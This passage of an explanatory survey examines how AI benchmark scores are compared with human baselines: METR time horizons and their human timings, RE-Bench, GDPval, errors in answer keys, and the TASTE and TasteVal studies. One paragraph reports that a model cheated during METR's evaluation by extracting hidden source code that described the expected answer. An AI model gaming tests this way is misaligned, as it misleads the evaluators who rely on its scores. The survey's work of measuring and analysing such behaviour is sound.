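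In the experiment by Kang and colleagues, agreement (kappa) between a model and the majority of people was about 0.4 at best, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others in the easiest condition. Gemini 3.8 Flash made far fewer mistakes than people, but its mistakes overlapped most with those of people who knew the question and had unlimited time.

A low kappa is evidence that a machine reaches its answers differently from people, and a sign that it may fail on questions people find easy. It isn't evidence against the machine's ability. A high kappa is weaker evidence that the machine and people use the same methods, because different methods can fail on the same items if those items are hard.

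### Which conditions to match

Researchers can try to give people and models the same information, time or tools, or to spend the same amount on each. They usually can't do all of these at once, so they have to choose according to the claim they want to make.

Information and preparation are the most important things to equalise when testing a claim that a model lacks an ability. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) gave people the same packets of evidence that GPT-4o had received and asked both whether particular scientific advances would happen. People answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and GPT-4o answered 52.5% correctly. The comparison shows that the evidence supplied doesn't explain GPT-4o's poor score. However, GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show this for current models, and the people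 could also draw on whatever they already knew.

Equal time is the right condition for a claim about speed, or about what someone can do before a deadline. *MentisOculi* (2026), a test of visual puzzles, gave people unlimited time. When the researchers counted only the correct answers given within 5 to 10 seconds, people did about as well as Gemini 3. People who knew they had ten seconds would probably have hurried or guessed and scored higher, so Gemini 3 would match people given even less time.

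Equal time is a poor measure of equal effort, because a model's speed depends on its hardware and on how much reasoning its settings allow. More reasoning also doesn't always improve results much. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed 90.8% of a set of computer tasks in an average of 90 seconds on a low setting, and 91.6% in 127 seconds on a much higher one. Limiting it to a 90-second average would therefore have lowered its score by less than a percentage point, while a person unfamiliar with the software might have done little more in that time than find the right menu.

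A test of who does a job better should let each side use its normal tools, while a test of unaided reasoning should remove tools or give both sides the same ones. For *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of understanding industrial machines, a robotics expert answered 60 questions and could use any tools except language models. The expert scored almost perfectly on the two easier levels, but not on questions about what would have happened if someone had intervened, for which no suitable software existed. The high scores therefore show only what a single expert could do with good software.

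When researchers don't control the conditions under which people work, it may be impossible to give people and AI systems the same tools. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used the times of the five fastest people to solve each problem on a public mathematics website. These people could submit as many wrong answers as they liked, and some may have had help from AI. Their times are a reasonable standard for comparing AI with the website's fastest users, whatever tools they had, but a poor one for comparing it with typical mathematicians working alone.

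Researchers who want to compare people and models on value for money should give both the same budget. On a harder set of computer tasks in *cua-speedrun*, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 59.9% at $2.91 per task, which would pay for just under six minutes of a person's time at $30 an hour. If people needed twenty minutes per task and got 80% right, they would be more accurate than Gemini but would cost more, at $10 per task. Reporting only a "human score" of 80% would leave out that difference in cost.

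A useful rule is to equalise any condition that could change the score but isn't part of the claim. If the claim is that a model understands pictures better than people, people should be able to zoom in, because eyesight and screen size aren't part of that claim. If the claim is that a model answers faster than people at the same accuracy, time should vary while accuracy stays equal. For both claims, people and the model should get the same questions, answer options and scoring. When conditions can't be matched exactly, as with a training session for people and a few examples in a model's prompt, researchers should test several versions and report which ones change the conclusion.

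## Timed comparisons with experts on long tasks

Besides giving people and models equal time, researchers can use the time people take on a task to measure its difficulty. Benchmark scores have no natural unit, and once models approach the maximum, the scores leave little room to measure further improvement. "This model can do tasks that take a professional about an hour" is easier to interpret, and researchers can extend the scale by adding longer tasks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, based its best-known measurement on this idea.

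### From working hours to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), originally titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's method. Its 170 tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as choosing which of four files is a shell script, take a few seconds. One eight-hour task is to make a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times faster.

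People attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of the successful times became the task's length. (If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the geometric mean is four hours, while the ordinary average is five.) Each model then attempted each task about eight times, and a program scored the attempts. Finally, Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each model:

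$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta\,(\ln h-\ln t),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model succeeds, $t$ is the time the task takes a human, and $\beta$ determines how steeply $p$ falls as tasks get longer. When $t=h$, $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon.

Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of 15-minute tasks and 25% of four-hour tasks. The left side of the first equation falls from 1.39 to −1.10, while the log of the time rises by ln 16 = 2.77, so $\beta$ is 2.49/2.77 ≈ 0.90. The curve crosses 50% at

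$$h=15\times e^{1.39/0.90}\approx 70\text{ minutes}.$$

The model's 80% horizon is only 15 minutes, and the curve predicts about a 15% chance of success on an eight-hour task. A real fit uses every task, but the calculation is the same in principle.

The models that Kwa and colleagues tested had 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) puts the 80% horizon at about a quarter of the 50% horizon. If an agent ran a constant risk of a fatal mistake for each minute the task would take a human, as a half-life implies, the ratio would be about a third (log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.32). Reliability therefore seems to start falling a little earlier than constant risk would predict.

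The 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3 in 2025, doubling about every seven months (207 days, 95% interval 166 to 240). The horizon describes the tasks' difficulty, not how long an agent can keep working. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of estimates last updated in May 2026, reports that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

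*How to game the METR plot* argues that the horizon may contain little information beyond ordinary accuracy. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives this some support, finding that METR's data fit better on almost every measure if all models share the same $\beta$. With a shared $\beta$, a model's horizon depends only on its overall success rate (weighted so that groups of similar tasks don't dominate), and the human times can't change which of two models ranks higher. The human times supply the unit, so the hours are only as meaningful as those timings.

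### Whose hours they are

METR's contractors were skilled professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They earned bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR recorded their screens to prevent cheating and discarded attempts that used forbidden AI tools. METR's own employees did the very short tasks with a special timer, because the usual setup added several seconds of overhead.

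The data cover more than 800 attempts and 2,529 hours of work. On the tasks that contractors did, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and METR ignored the failures when it calculated how long a task takes. If two people succeed in two and eight hours while two others give up after six and eight, the task's official length is four hours, the geometric mean of the two successful times. An employer would have to pay all four people for a total of 24 hours, or 12 hours per success.

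Kwa and colleagues left failures out because the pay scheme rewarded contractors for guessing or giving up early and moving on to a more profitable task, so failures were often poor evidence about the task. They calculated a time horizon of only about 1.5 hours for the contractors themselves, which they consider artificially low. Contractors could be paid for up to eight hours per task. Kwa and colleagues also acknowledge that counting only successes underestimates how long tasks take, especially the longest ones, on which fewer than half of attempts often succeeded.

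*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the human data and found that accounting for failed attempts raises models' horizons by 28–47%. This correction is substantial but small compared with the uncertainty about which people should be timed.

METR had no usable human times for some tasks. In the original set, it estimated the length of 21 tasks from similar tasks and less formal trials. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks in the enlarged set had expert estimates instead of measured times, and the rest typically had about four attempts each.

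How well people know the material matters even more. Kwa and colleagues took five real problems from one of METR's code repositories and compared how long contractors and the staff who maintained the repository took to solve them. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, though both fixed it perfectly. On another, the maintainer needed 20 minutes, while the contractor spent 113 and produced a solution that still needed changes.

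The AI agents did about as well on these problems as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times predicted. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer. If the ratio from these five problems held generally, someone who knew the code would need only 7 to 24 minutes for such a task. Neither figure is the single correct human time, because the contractor's is more useful to a company considering outside help, and the maintainer's to one deciding whether its own engineers should hand over their work to AI.

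### When errors in the timings change the trend

Suppose METR learned that everyone it timed had worked at half speed, so it halved every task's length. Each model's curve would fit exactly as before with its horizon $h$ also halved, so a 12-hour horizon would become 6 hours. The doubling time would stay the same because every model's horizon would shrink by the same factor. A forecast of when models will reach a given horizon would move later by one doubling time. Even a tenfold error would move it by only 3.3 doubling times, or just under two years at the original rate.

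An error that varies with task length is more serious, because it stretches or compresses the scale. If the correct time is $c\,t^{\gamma}$ instead of $t$, a horizon of $h$ becomes $c\,h^{\gamma}$, and the doubling time $D$ becomes

$$D'=\frac{D}{\gamma}.$$

For example, if one-minute tasks are assigned the right length but eight-hour tasks should count as 32 hours, $\gamma$ is ln 1920 / ln 480 ≈ 1.22. A seven-month doubling time would then really be 5.7 months.

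Several features of the human timings could have this effect.

| Feature | Effect on task lengths | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving out failed attempts | long tasks look too short | too slow |
| Giving the harder tasks to stronger people | long tasks look too short | too slow |
| Counting time spent reading instructions | short tasks look too long | too slow |
| Underestimating easy tasks | short tasks look too short | too fast |
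| Overestimating long tasks | long tasks look too long | too fast |

In 50 recordings that Kwa and colleagues watched, people doing short tasks (5 to 15 minutes) spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

Easy tasks were underestimated in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in public software. Its task lengths are annotators' estimates for an engineer who has had a few hours to get to know the code, and METR's contractors took much longer than these estimates on the easiest problems. When task length was measured by the estimates, models' time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. Kwa and colleagues think the estimates may explain some of the difference.

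ErnestScribbler found the trend fairly robust. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, though a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, because METR hasn't released the necessary data.

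Changing the tasks made more difference. When METR (2026) moved to the larger set in January, the doubling time for the whole period hardly changed, at 196.5 days, but for models released since 2023 it fell from about 165 days to 131.

A steady doubling of time horizons also needn't mean a steady increase in ability. Nguyen and Fithian used AI systems' results to estimate how difficult each task was for them. Difficulty rose fairly evenly with the log of human time, except that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that measured horizons have grown exponentially, but some of the jumps required a smaller gain in ability than their size suggests.

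### Tasks too long to time

Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By then, the best models were succeeding at most of them, leaving few of the failures needed to estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%.

In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that interval covers about 16 months of progress. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally, and notes that METR more often had to guess how long humans would take on long tasks. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

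Timing people on longer tasks is slow and expensive. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, four attempts at a 40-hour task would cost $16,000, and some of the four would probably fail. For a set of 50 such tasks, the human attempts alone would cost $800,000.

METR responded on November 20, 2026, with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), which added much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human times in the new set are estimates. Horizons have almost certainly grown a great deal since Opus 4.6, but the exact rate is less clear, because switching from measured to estimated times as tasks get longer can create a false acceleration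 or hide a real one. Timing people on even a small random sample of the week-long tasks would show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

Cheating also complicates these comparisons. In June, METR (2026) began measuring the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected such attempts and whether it counted them as successes. People can cheat too, but METR could watch recordings of their attempts and discard any that involved cheating.

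METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September on just five tasks, focusing on long, difficult ones. They included a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Tests like this can compare a model's solution directly with people's best work, without anyone having to estimate how many hours the task would take a person.

### Rankings that depend on the time allowed

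RE-Bench supplied the eight-hour research tasks in METR's original task set. One of its seven tasks is to make a training script run faster without changing its behaviour. Another is to repair a language model with scrambled word representations. Contractors had eight hours per task to get the highest score they could, and they were allowed to use AI tools.

RE-Bench (2024) compared these experts with AI agents given the same total time, and which group did better depended on how much time they had. With two hours per task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours split across several attempts, counting only the best attempt, the experts scored about twice as high as the best agent.

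The likely reason is that agents could write and test a solution more than ten times as fast as people, but soon stopped improving. People spent much of the first two hours understanding the problem and then kept finding better ideas.

The ratios shouldn't be taken too literally, because they depend on RE-Bench's scale, where the solution everyone starts with scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. If an expert's program scores 0.1 and an agent's scores 0.4, the agent has closed four times as much of the gap between those two solutions, but its program isn't four times as fast. A different starting solution would change the ratio but not who was ahead on any one task.

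METR's time horizon mostly leaves out how the comparison between people and models changes with the time allowed. Kwa and colleagues assigned each RE-Bench task a length of eight hours and counted a model as successful if it reached the average score of people who had worked for seven to nine hours. A model that was far better than people after two hours but then stalled just below this threshold would have failed. The agents in the original comparison are now two years old, and the point at which people overtake the best agent has probably moved well beyond eight hours. Scores at several time limits are needed to determine whether people still overtake it eventually.

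### Comparing the finished work

Many professional tasks can't be scored automatically. For GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks from 44 occupations, along with their own finished work, such as a legal brief or a spreadsheet. The tasks took them about seven hours on average. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the person's work with a model's, without knowing which was which, and chose the better one or called it a tie.

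Claude Opus 4.1 was the strongest model at first, with work rated as good as or better than the professional's in just under 48% of comparisons. OpenAI reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, and much stronger models have come out since. Both figures count ties in the model's favour, so a result of 48% means that reviewers preferred the professional's work in 52% of comparisons, but it doesn't show how often they preferred the model's.

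Opus 4.1 did particularly well on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy. Appearance is part of a slide deck's quality, but style can also bias blind ratings. GDPval compares one finished product from each side, so the results don't show how either would do with more time.

TasteVal, the test of choosing and interpreting experiments, compares how much people and models achieve with the same resource. Jaffe and Sherburn reported in October 2026 that, across eight open-ended AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best expert attempt at each task, meaning it needed roughly 43% as much to get as far.

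This is strong evidence about a skill that many people expected to remain human for longer. Because an AI agent did the programming for both sides, faster typing or better knowledge of a software library can't explain the lead. But the best expert attempt is a lower standard than it sounds, since 24 experts doing one task each would make only about three attempts per task. The efficiency figure covers only the experiments, so it doesn't show which side would be cheaper once salaries and the cost of running Opus are included.

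### Attempts, tools and money

METR's horizon is based on a model's average success over several attempts, and other scoring rules would give very different results. In the earlier worked example, the model had a 25% chance of completing a four-hour task. If one success in five independent attempts were enough, its chance would be 1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%, and the same model's 50% horizon would rise from 70 minutes to more than four hours.

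Real attempts aren't independent, however. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Extra attempts could help only with the mixed tasks, so they could not raise its success rate much above two thirds, whereas five independent attempts with a 50% chance each would have produced at least one success 97% of the time.

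Several attempts are useful only if someone can tell which one worked. An automatic test may do this almost for free, but a person may need an hour to check a contract or a complicated change to a program. Suppose a task takes a $100-an-hour professional two hours, while an agent costs $20 per attempt and succeeds half the time. With half an hour of checking per attempt, the expected cost of a success is

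$$\frac{\$20+\$50}{0.5}=\$140,$$

compared with $200 for the professional. With an hour of checking, it rises to $240, and the professional is cheaper. The agent's success rate is the same in both cases, so its time horizon can't settle which one to hire. OpenAI reported that models completed GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and more cheaply than the professionals, but this left out the time people would spend checking and correcting the work.

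If newer models do better partly because they generate far more text per attempt, some of the increase in time horizons comes from higher spending. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, discusses this question. Plotting the horizon at a fixed cost per task, such as 10% of what the human expert would charge, would separate the effect of higher spending from that of better models.

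The tools people use are also becoming harder to specify. METR excluded most attempts in which contractors used AI, but allowed AI on the RE-Bench tasks, where it may have raised the human scores. Most software engineers now work with AI assistants. Unaided human time is still a good fixed unit for comparing this year's models with last year's, but it is becoming a less accurate guide to how long the work would take a company.

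### Tidy tasks and real jobs

METR says that an eight-hour time horizon doesn't mean AI can do a professional's day of work, but people often treat the time horizon as a forecast of which jobs AI will take over. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, posts that share the graph imply, or state outright, that models may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

Its tasks are tidier than most work. A program can check the answers, little changes unless the agent changes it, and a single mistake rarely ruins everything. Nobody has to negotiate with a colleague or work out what a client really wants. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness" and found that, among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. But performance improved at a similar rate on both. If this also holds for much messier work, models are worse at real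 jobs than at these tasks, but are improving just as fast at both.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's November update also included messier tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Most research ideas aren't worth pursuing, so how disappointing the lack of useful designs is depends on how often METR would use a human researcher's proposal. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There were too few tasks for either result to show how quickly the gap is closing.

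Data from inside AI companies also suggest a large gap. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared horizons on employees' real tasks with estimates based on METR's graph. At an 80% success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as the real-task horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. Faisal gives the real-task horizons as about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine for Google. The METR-based estimates are themselves extrapolated from a broader index of benchmark scores.

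Much of this gap could come from differences in the human baselines. If the companies measured tasks by how long they take employees who know the code, the same tasks would take METR's contractors longer. Dividing the gaps by the 5-to-18-fold difference in completion time between contractors and maintainers leaves a factor of about 2 to 8. Messier tasks could plausibly account for the rest.

However, a constant difference in familiarity can't explain a growing gap, just as halving every human time doesn't change the trend. Naam finds that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's graph would predict. OpenAI's figures for success on longer tasks look less discouraging. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that the unaided success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from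 23% in March to 46% in October. With the $\beta$ of 0.90 from the worked example, that increase corresponds to a horizon a little over three times as long, or one doubling about every four months, which is close to METR's latest rate.

The two findings cover different periods and success rates, and both depend on which tasks employees chose to hand over. As models improve, employees probably give them harder work, which would make progress look slower than it is. A company could largely remove this problem by keeping a random sample of past tasks, having employees and outside contractors time themselves on it, and rerunning each new model on the same sample. Randomised trials measure whether people finish their own work faster with AI, so they don't require converting tasks into hours.

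## When the human answers are wrong or disputed

A model's score depends on how often its answers match an answer key, which people usually write. When models were much weaker than the people who wrote the keys, a few mistakes in a key hardly mattered. But on tests where the best models now score close to the maximum, many of the answers still marked wrong may be due to mistakes in the key.

### How a wrong key limits a score

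Suppose that a fraction $e$ of the keys are wrong. If a system correctly answers a share $a$ of the sound questions, and gives the key's wrong answer to a share $m$ of the others, its score is

$$(1-e)\,a+e\,m.$$

If 6% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a solver that answers every question correctly scores 94%. A weaker system might correctly answer 96% of the questions whose keys are right and match 80% of the wrong keys, perhaps because it learned from the same textbooks as the people who wrote the keys. It would score 0.94 × 0.96 + 0.06 × 0.80 ≈ 95%. That ranks it above the perfect solver, although it answers at most 91% of the questions correctly.

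A system that matches every wrong answer key can overtake a perfect solver only if it also gets at least about 93.6% of the questions with correct keys right. A few wrong keys can therefore easily reverse the order of two excellent systems, but they won't make a mediocre system look like the best one.

Errors in an answer key can also raise the human baseline. If the people who take a test share a misconception with the people who wrote it, they get credit for a wrong answer, and a model that answers correctly looks worse than they do.

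### Errors in well-known tests

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a program to flag suspicious labels and had crowd workers check them. They estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set were wrong. That is more than the 5.1% error rate of ImageNet's best-known human annotator, though the annotator was allowed five guesses per photograph, which made it easier to match a doubtful label. On the mislabelled photographs, the models that agreed most with the original labels tended to agree least with the corrected labels, so part of their apparent skill came from reproducing the labellers' mistakes.

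In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) had experts re-examine a sample of questions from the benchmark's subjects and estimated that 6.49% contained an error. In virology, 57% of the questions they examined had errors. Some of the flawed questions were unclear or had more than one right option, so the highest achievable score isn't simply 93.5%. Leading models score above 90%, and flawed questions could account for much of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Correcting the errors also changed how some models ranked.

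The problem can be worse in tests designed to be hard for AI. Humanity's Last Exam, a 2025 collection of expert-written questions, accepted only questions that leading models had failed. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that 29% of its text-only chemistry and biology questions had answers that conflicted with published research. The exam's developers later reviewed a similar group of questions and estimated that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. They also started a version of the exam that they can keep revising.

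Rejecting questions that models answer "correctly" raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and models correctly answer 80% of the questions with right keys but never match a wrong key. All 50 questions with wrong keys remain, but only 190 of the other 950 do, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

### Physics problems with mistaken solutions

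Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, didn't filter their questions in this way. They asked specialists for 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, and kept even those that AI could solve. Most contributors adapted a calculation from one of their own recent papers, for example by moving a problem about black holes from five dimensions to four. The answers are numbers that are very hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert working without AI about a day or less.

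GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 with web access and 46 without it. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 either way. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so small differences could be luck.

Astra's score was lower at first, in the "late eighties", according to Suvrat Raju, a physicist who helped run the study (quoted in Tabarrok, 2026, *Astra Held Its Ground (Truth)*). When the researchers looked into the apparent mistakes, the models kept responding that the experts' answers were wrong. The researchers went back to the experts, who found subtle errors in several of their own calculations. After the experts corrected these errors, Astra's answers turned out to be right.

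The number of correct answers rose from 43 or 44 to 49, so five or six verdicts changed. Some of these changes may not reflect experts' mistakes, because Chandra and colleagues also widened the grading key for two problems that hadn't fully specified their conventions. But even four mistakes would mean that specialists got 8% of their own problems wrong, with no time limit and often with working code from an earlier paper. This is an accidental human baseline, and it probably overstates how well another specialist would do, since they would have had to reconstruct the calculation first.

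Disagreement with the experts was good evidence of ability here because the experts could redo the calculation, and an expert correcting a mistake would be very unlikely to arrive at the same long number as Astra by chance. But if an expert and a model both relied on the same faulty published formula, they would agree, and nobody would have had a reason to recheck the answer. Rechecking a random sample of the answers on which they agreed would show how often this happens.

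Astra's one remaining failure is hard to classify. The problem shows a curve and asks for a simple differential equation that produces it. No model found an acceptable one, but Chandra and colleagues say the intended solution plays on the terms in the question and the problem's author had information the solver lacked. They kept the problem because researchers often have to work from slightly imprecise data. Failing such a question is weaker evidence about a model's physics ability than failing a well-defined calculation.

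### Questions without an agreed answer

Experts can correct a calculation, but there may be no correct answer to whether a joke is funny or an action is permissible. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) checked how well people agree with the official answers to questions of this kind. They took 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks and collected 2,685 responses from 117 online participants, about ten per question. Participants rated each possible answer from 0 to 100 and said how confident they were.

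| Benchmark | Agreement with the official answer |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| Irony | 73% |
| Dark humour | 73% |
| Reasoning about fantasy worlds | 73% |
| Moral permissibility | 72% |
| Social situations | 68% |
| Supportive or unsupportive language | 45% |

Across all nine benchmarks, including two on what other people think and believe, agreement averaged 69.7%. For supportive language, guessing would have given 50%, so the official answers did not help predict what people thought of these 30 statements. One statement was "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art." The official answer is "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness at 69 out of 100 on average, so a model that agreed with most people would be marked wrong.

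An average agreement of 70% with the answer key could mean that people split 70 to 30 on every question, or that they all agreed with the key on 70% of the questions and all rejected its answer on the rest. The second case has a consensus, which the key gets wrong on 30% of the questions, while the first has none. Careless participants would also lower agreement, so researchers need to see the spread of answers to each question before they conclude that the key is wrong.

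Ying and colleagues distinguish "human-level" systems, which score as well as people, from "human-like" ones, which also share people's uncertainty and pattern of mistakes. To test whether a system is human-like, they recommend comparing its answers with the whole distribution of people's answers. If 70% of people find a text ironic, a model that always labels it ironic matches the majority but doesn't reflect the other 30%. They don't recommend this comparison for mathematics, where copying people's mistakes would make a model worse.

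When a model's answer differs from the answer key on such questions, it may be wrong about what people think, or it may match the view of a large minority or even the majority. It can't show that everyone is wrong about whether they find a statement supportive. Moral questions are harder because many philosophers think a majority can be mistaken about what is permissible, and a survey can't settle whether the majority is mistaken.

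### Predicting experts' preferences

Some research proposals lead to better research than others, but nobody knows in advance which ones will. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models can predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher prefers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

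The researchers' first opinions made a poor answer key. On proposals written for the same question, they agreed with researchers outside their discussion pair 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement was 68% among judgements that a researcher still felt strongly confident about after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only these judgements, and only where the two scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs, on which estimated human accuracy is 77%.

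Baig and colleagues estimated the 77% by comparing the correct answer for each pair, which was one researcher's preference, with scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with that person. It isn't a score from people who took the test. Different people had often scored the two proposals, and Baig and colleagues think this makes the estimate slightly too low because some people score more generously than others. The estimate could also be too high, because they justified their filters partly by how much the filters raised agreement in the same data. One researcher supplied about 40% of the correct answers, so the test partly measures how well a model predicts that person's preferences.

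The 19 models scored between 41% and 60%. Baig and colleagues describe the best, Claude Fable 5, as narrowly above chance and the others as within the range expected from guessing. Someone guessing on 92 independent pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, and the actual range is wider because the same proposals appear in many pairs. Removing the four most repeated proposals left 52 pairs, on which Fable 5 scored 62% and the human estimate fell to about 70%. The gap shrank from 17 points to 8, and 52 pairs are too few to be confident that there is a gap.

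Even a perfect judge of proposals wouldn't score 100%. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each expert identifies it with probability $q$, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability

$$q^2+(1-q)^2.$$

If this is 77%, $q$ is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would match the key 87% of the time. A model could therefore judge better than the experts yet score only slightly above 77%. If the experts share a bias, such as favouring a fashionable technique, a better judge could score below them.

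The models' disagreement is still probably mostly error. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, although order has no bearing on which proposal is better. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. On the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers agreed with the key, Fable 5 was right only 64% of the time.

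The test conditions may have limited both the people and the models. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and couldn't search the web. The models also couldn't discuss the proposals with a partner, which had helped the people.

A model classified the reasons experts disagreed, using transcripts of their recorded discussions. It attributed about 37% of disagreements to misreading, confusing text, an ambiguous question or not knowing about earlier work. More time and better writing would fix most of these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations, which an experiment could settle. But 21% came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. In those cases, a model's answer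 can differ from an expert's without either being wrong.

*TasteVal* avoids this problem by scoring the results of experiments instead of agreement with experts. On that measure, Claude Opus 5.5's lead over the best expert attempts is unlikely to be luck, since the 95% interval for its relative efficiency runs from 1.15 to 4.37. The two results are compatible because designing the next experiment on a fixed problem is a different skill from choosing a four-month project. But a model with good ideas that experts didn't recognise could do well on *TasteVal* and badly on *TASTE*.

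### Measuring beyond the best people

Manheim argues in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that this difficulty will spread. Evaluators compare systems' answers with answers that experts have approved, which works as long as the experts are better. Once a system overtakes them, its best answers start to count as mistakes. In chess, for example, grandmasters in 1970 could have measured a program's progress by grading its moves, and the grades would have ranked programs correctly for decades. By the late 1990s the grades would have become unreliable, and ten years later meaningless.

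He concludes that in most fields we won't know when AI becomes superhuman. This seems too pessimistic for fields where people can check an answer they couldn't have found themselves, as the physicists did with Astra's. His conclusion is more convincing for tasks like medical treatment, where doctors might reject a better recommendation because it looked wrong to them, and never find out that it would have worked.

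Mathematics has the cleanest solution, because a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean. The checker doesn't need the mathematical ability of whoever wrote the proof. Chandra and colleagues cite AI solutions to two famous open problems, one about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids and one about percolation, and both have formal versions. An open problem also has a human baseline, since everyone who has tried it has failed. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but this is usually much easier than checking the proof.

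In some fields, physical outcomes can replace expert opinion. Suppose a system reports cancer in ten scans that radiologists consider clear, and six of those patients have a detectable tumour a year later. The system made ten mistakes if scored against the radiologists, but at most four if scored against the outcomes, and it found six cancers that the radiologists had missed. This method requires following up the patients, however, and Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. Outcomes can also fail to show the full extent of a system's ability. He notes that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than people, but since they must obey the speed limit, nobody learns whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

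Outcomes can also be expensive to collect. Each of the 50 proposals in *TASTE* was meant to take two people four months, with up to $15,000 of computing a month. Carrying out all of them would take 400 person-months and as much as $3 million of computing, and experts might still disagree about which results were most valuable.

Contests between systems are cheaper. In chess, a player whose rating is $D$ points higher than an opponent's has an expected score of

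$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-D/400}},$$

where a draw counts as half a win. An engine rated 400 points above the best human should score 91% against that person. A second engine, 400 points above the first, should score 99%. The human would lose almost every game to either and might not be able to tell which was stronger, but the second engine's 91% against the first would make it obvious.

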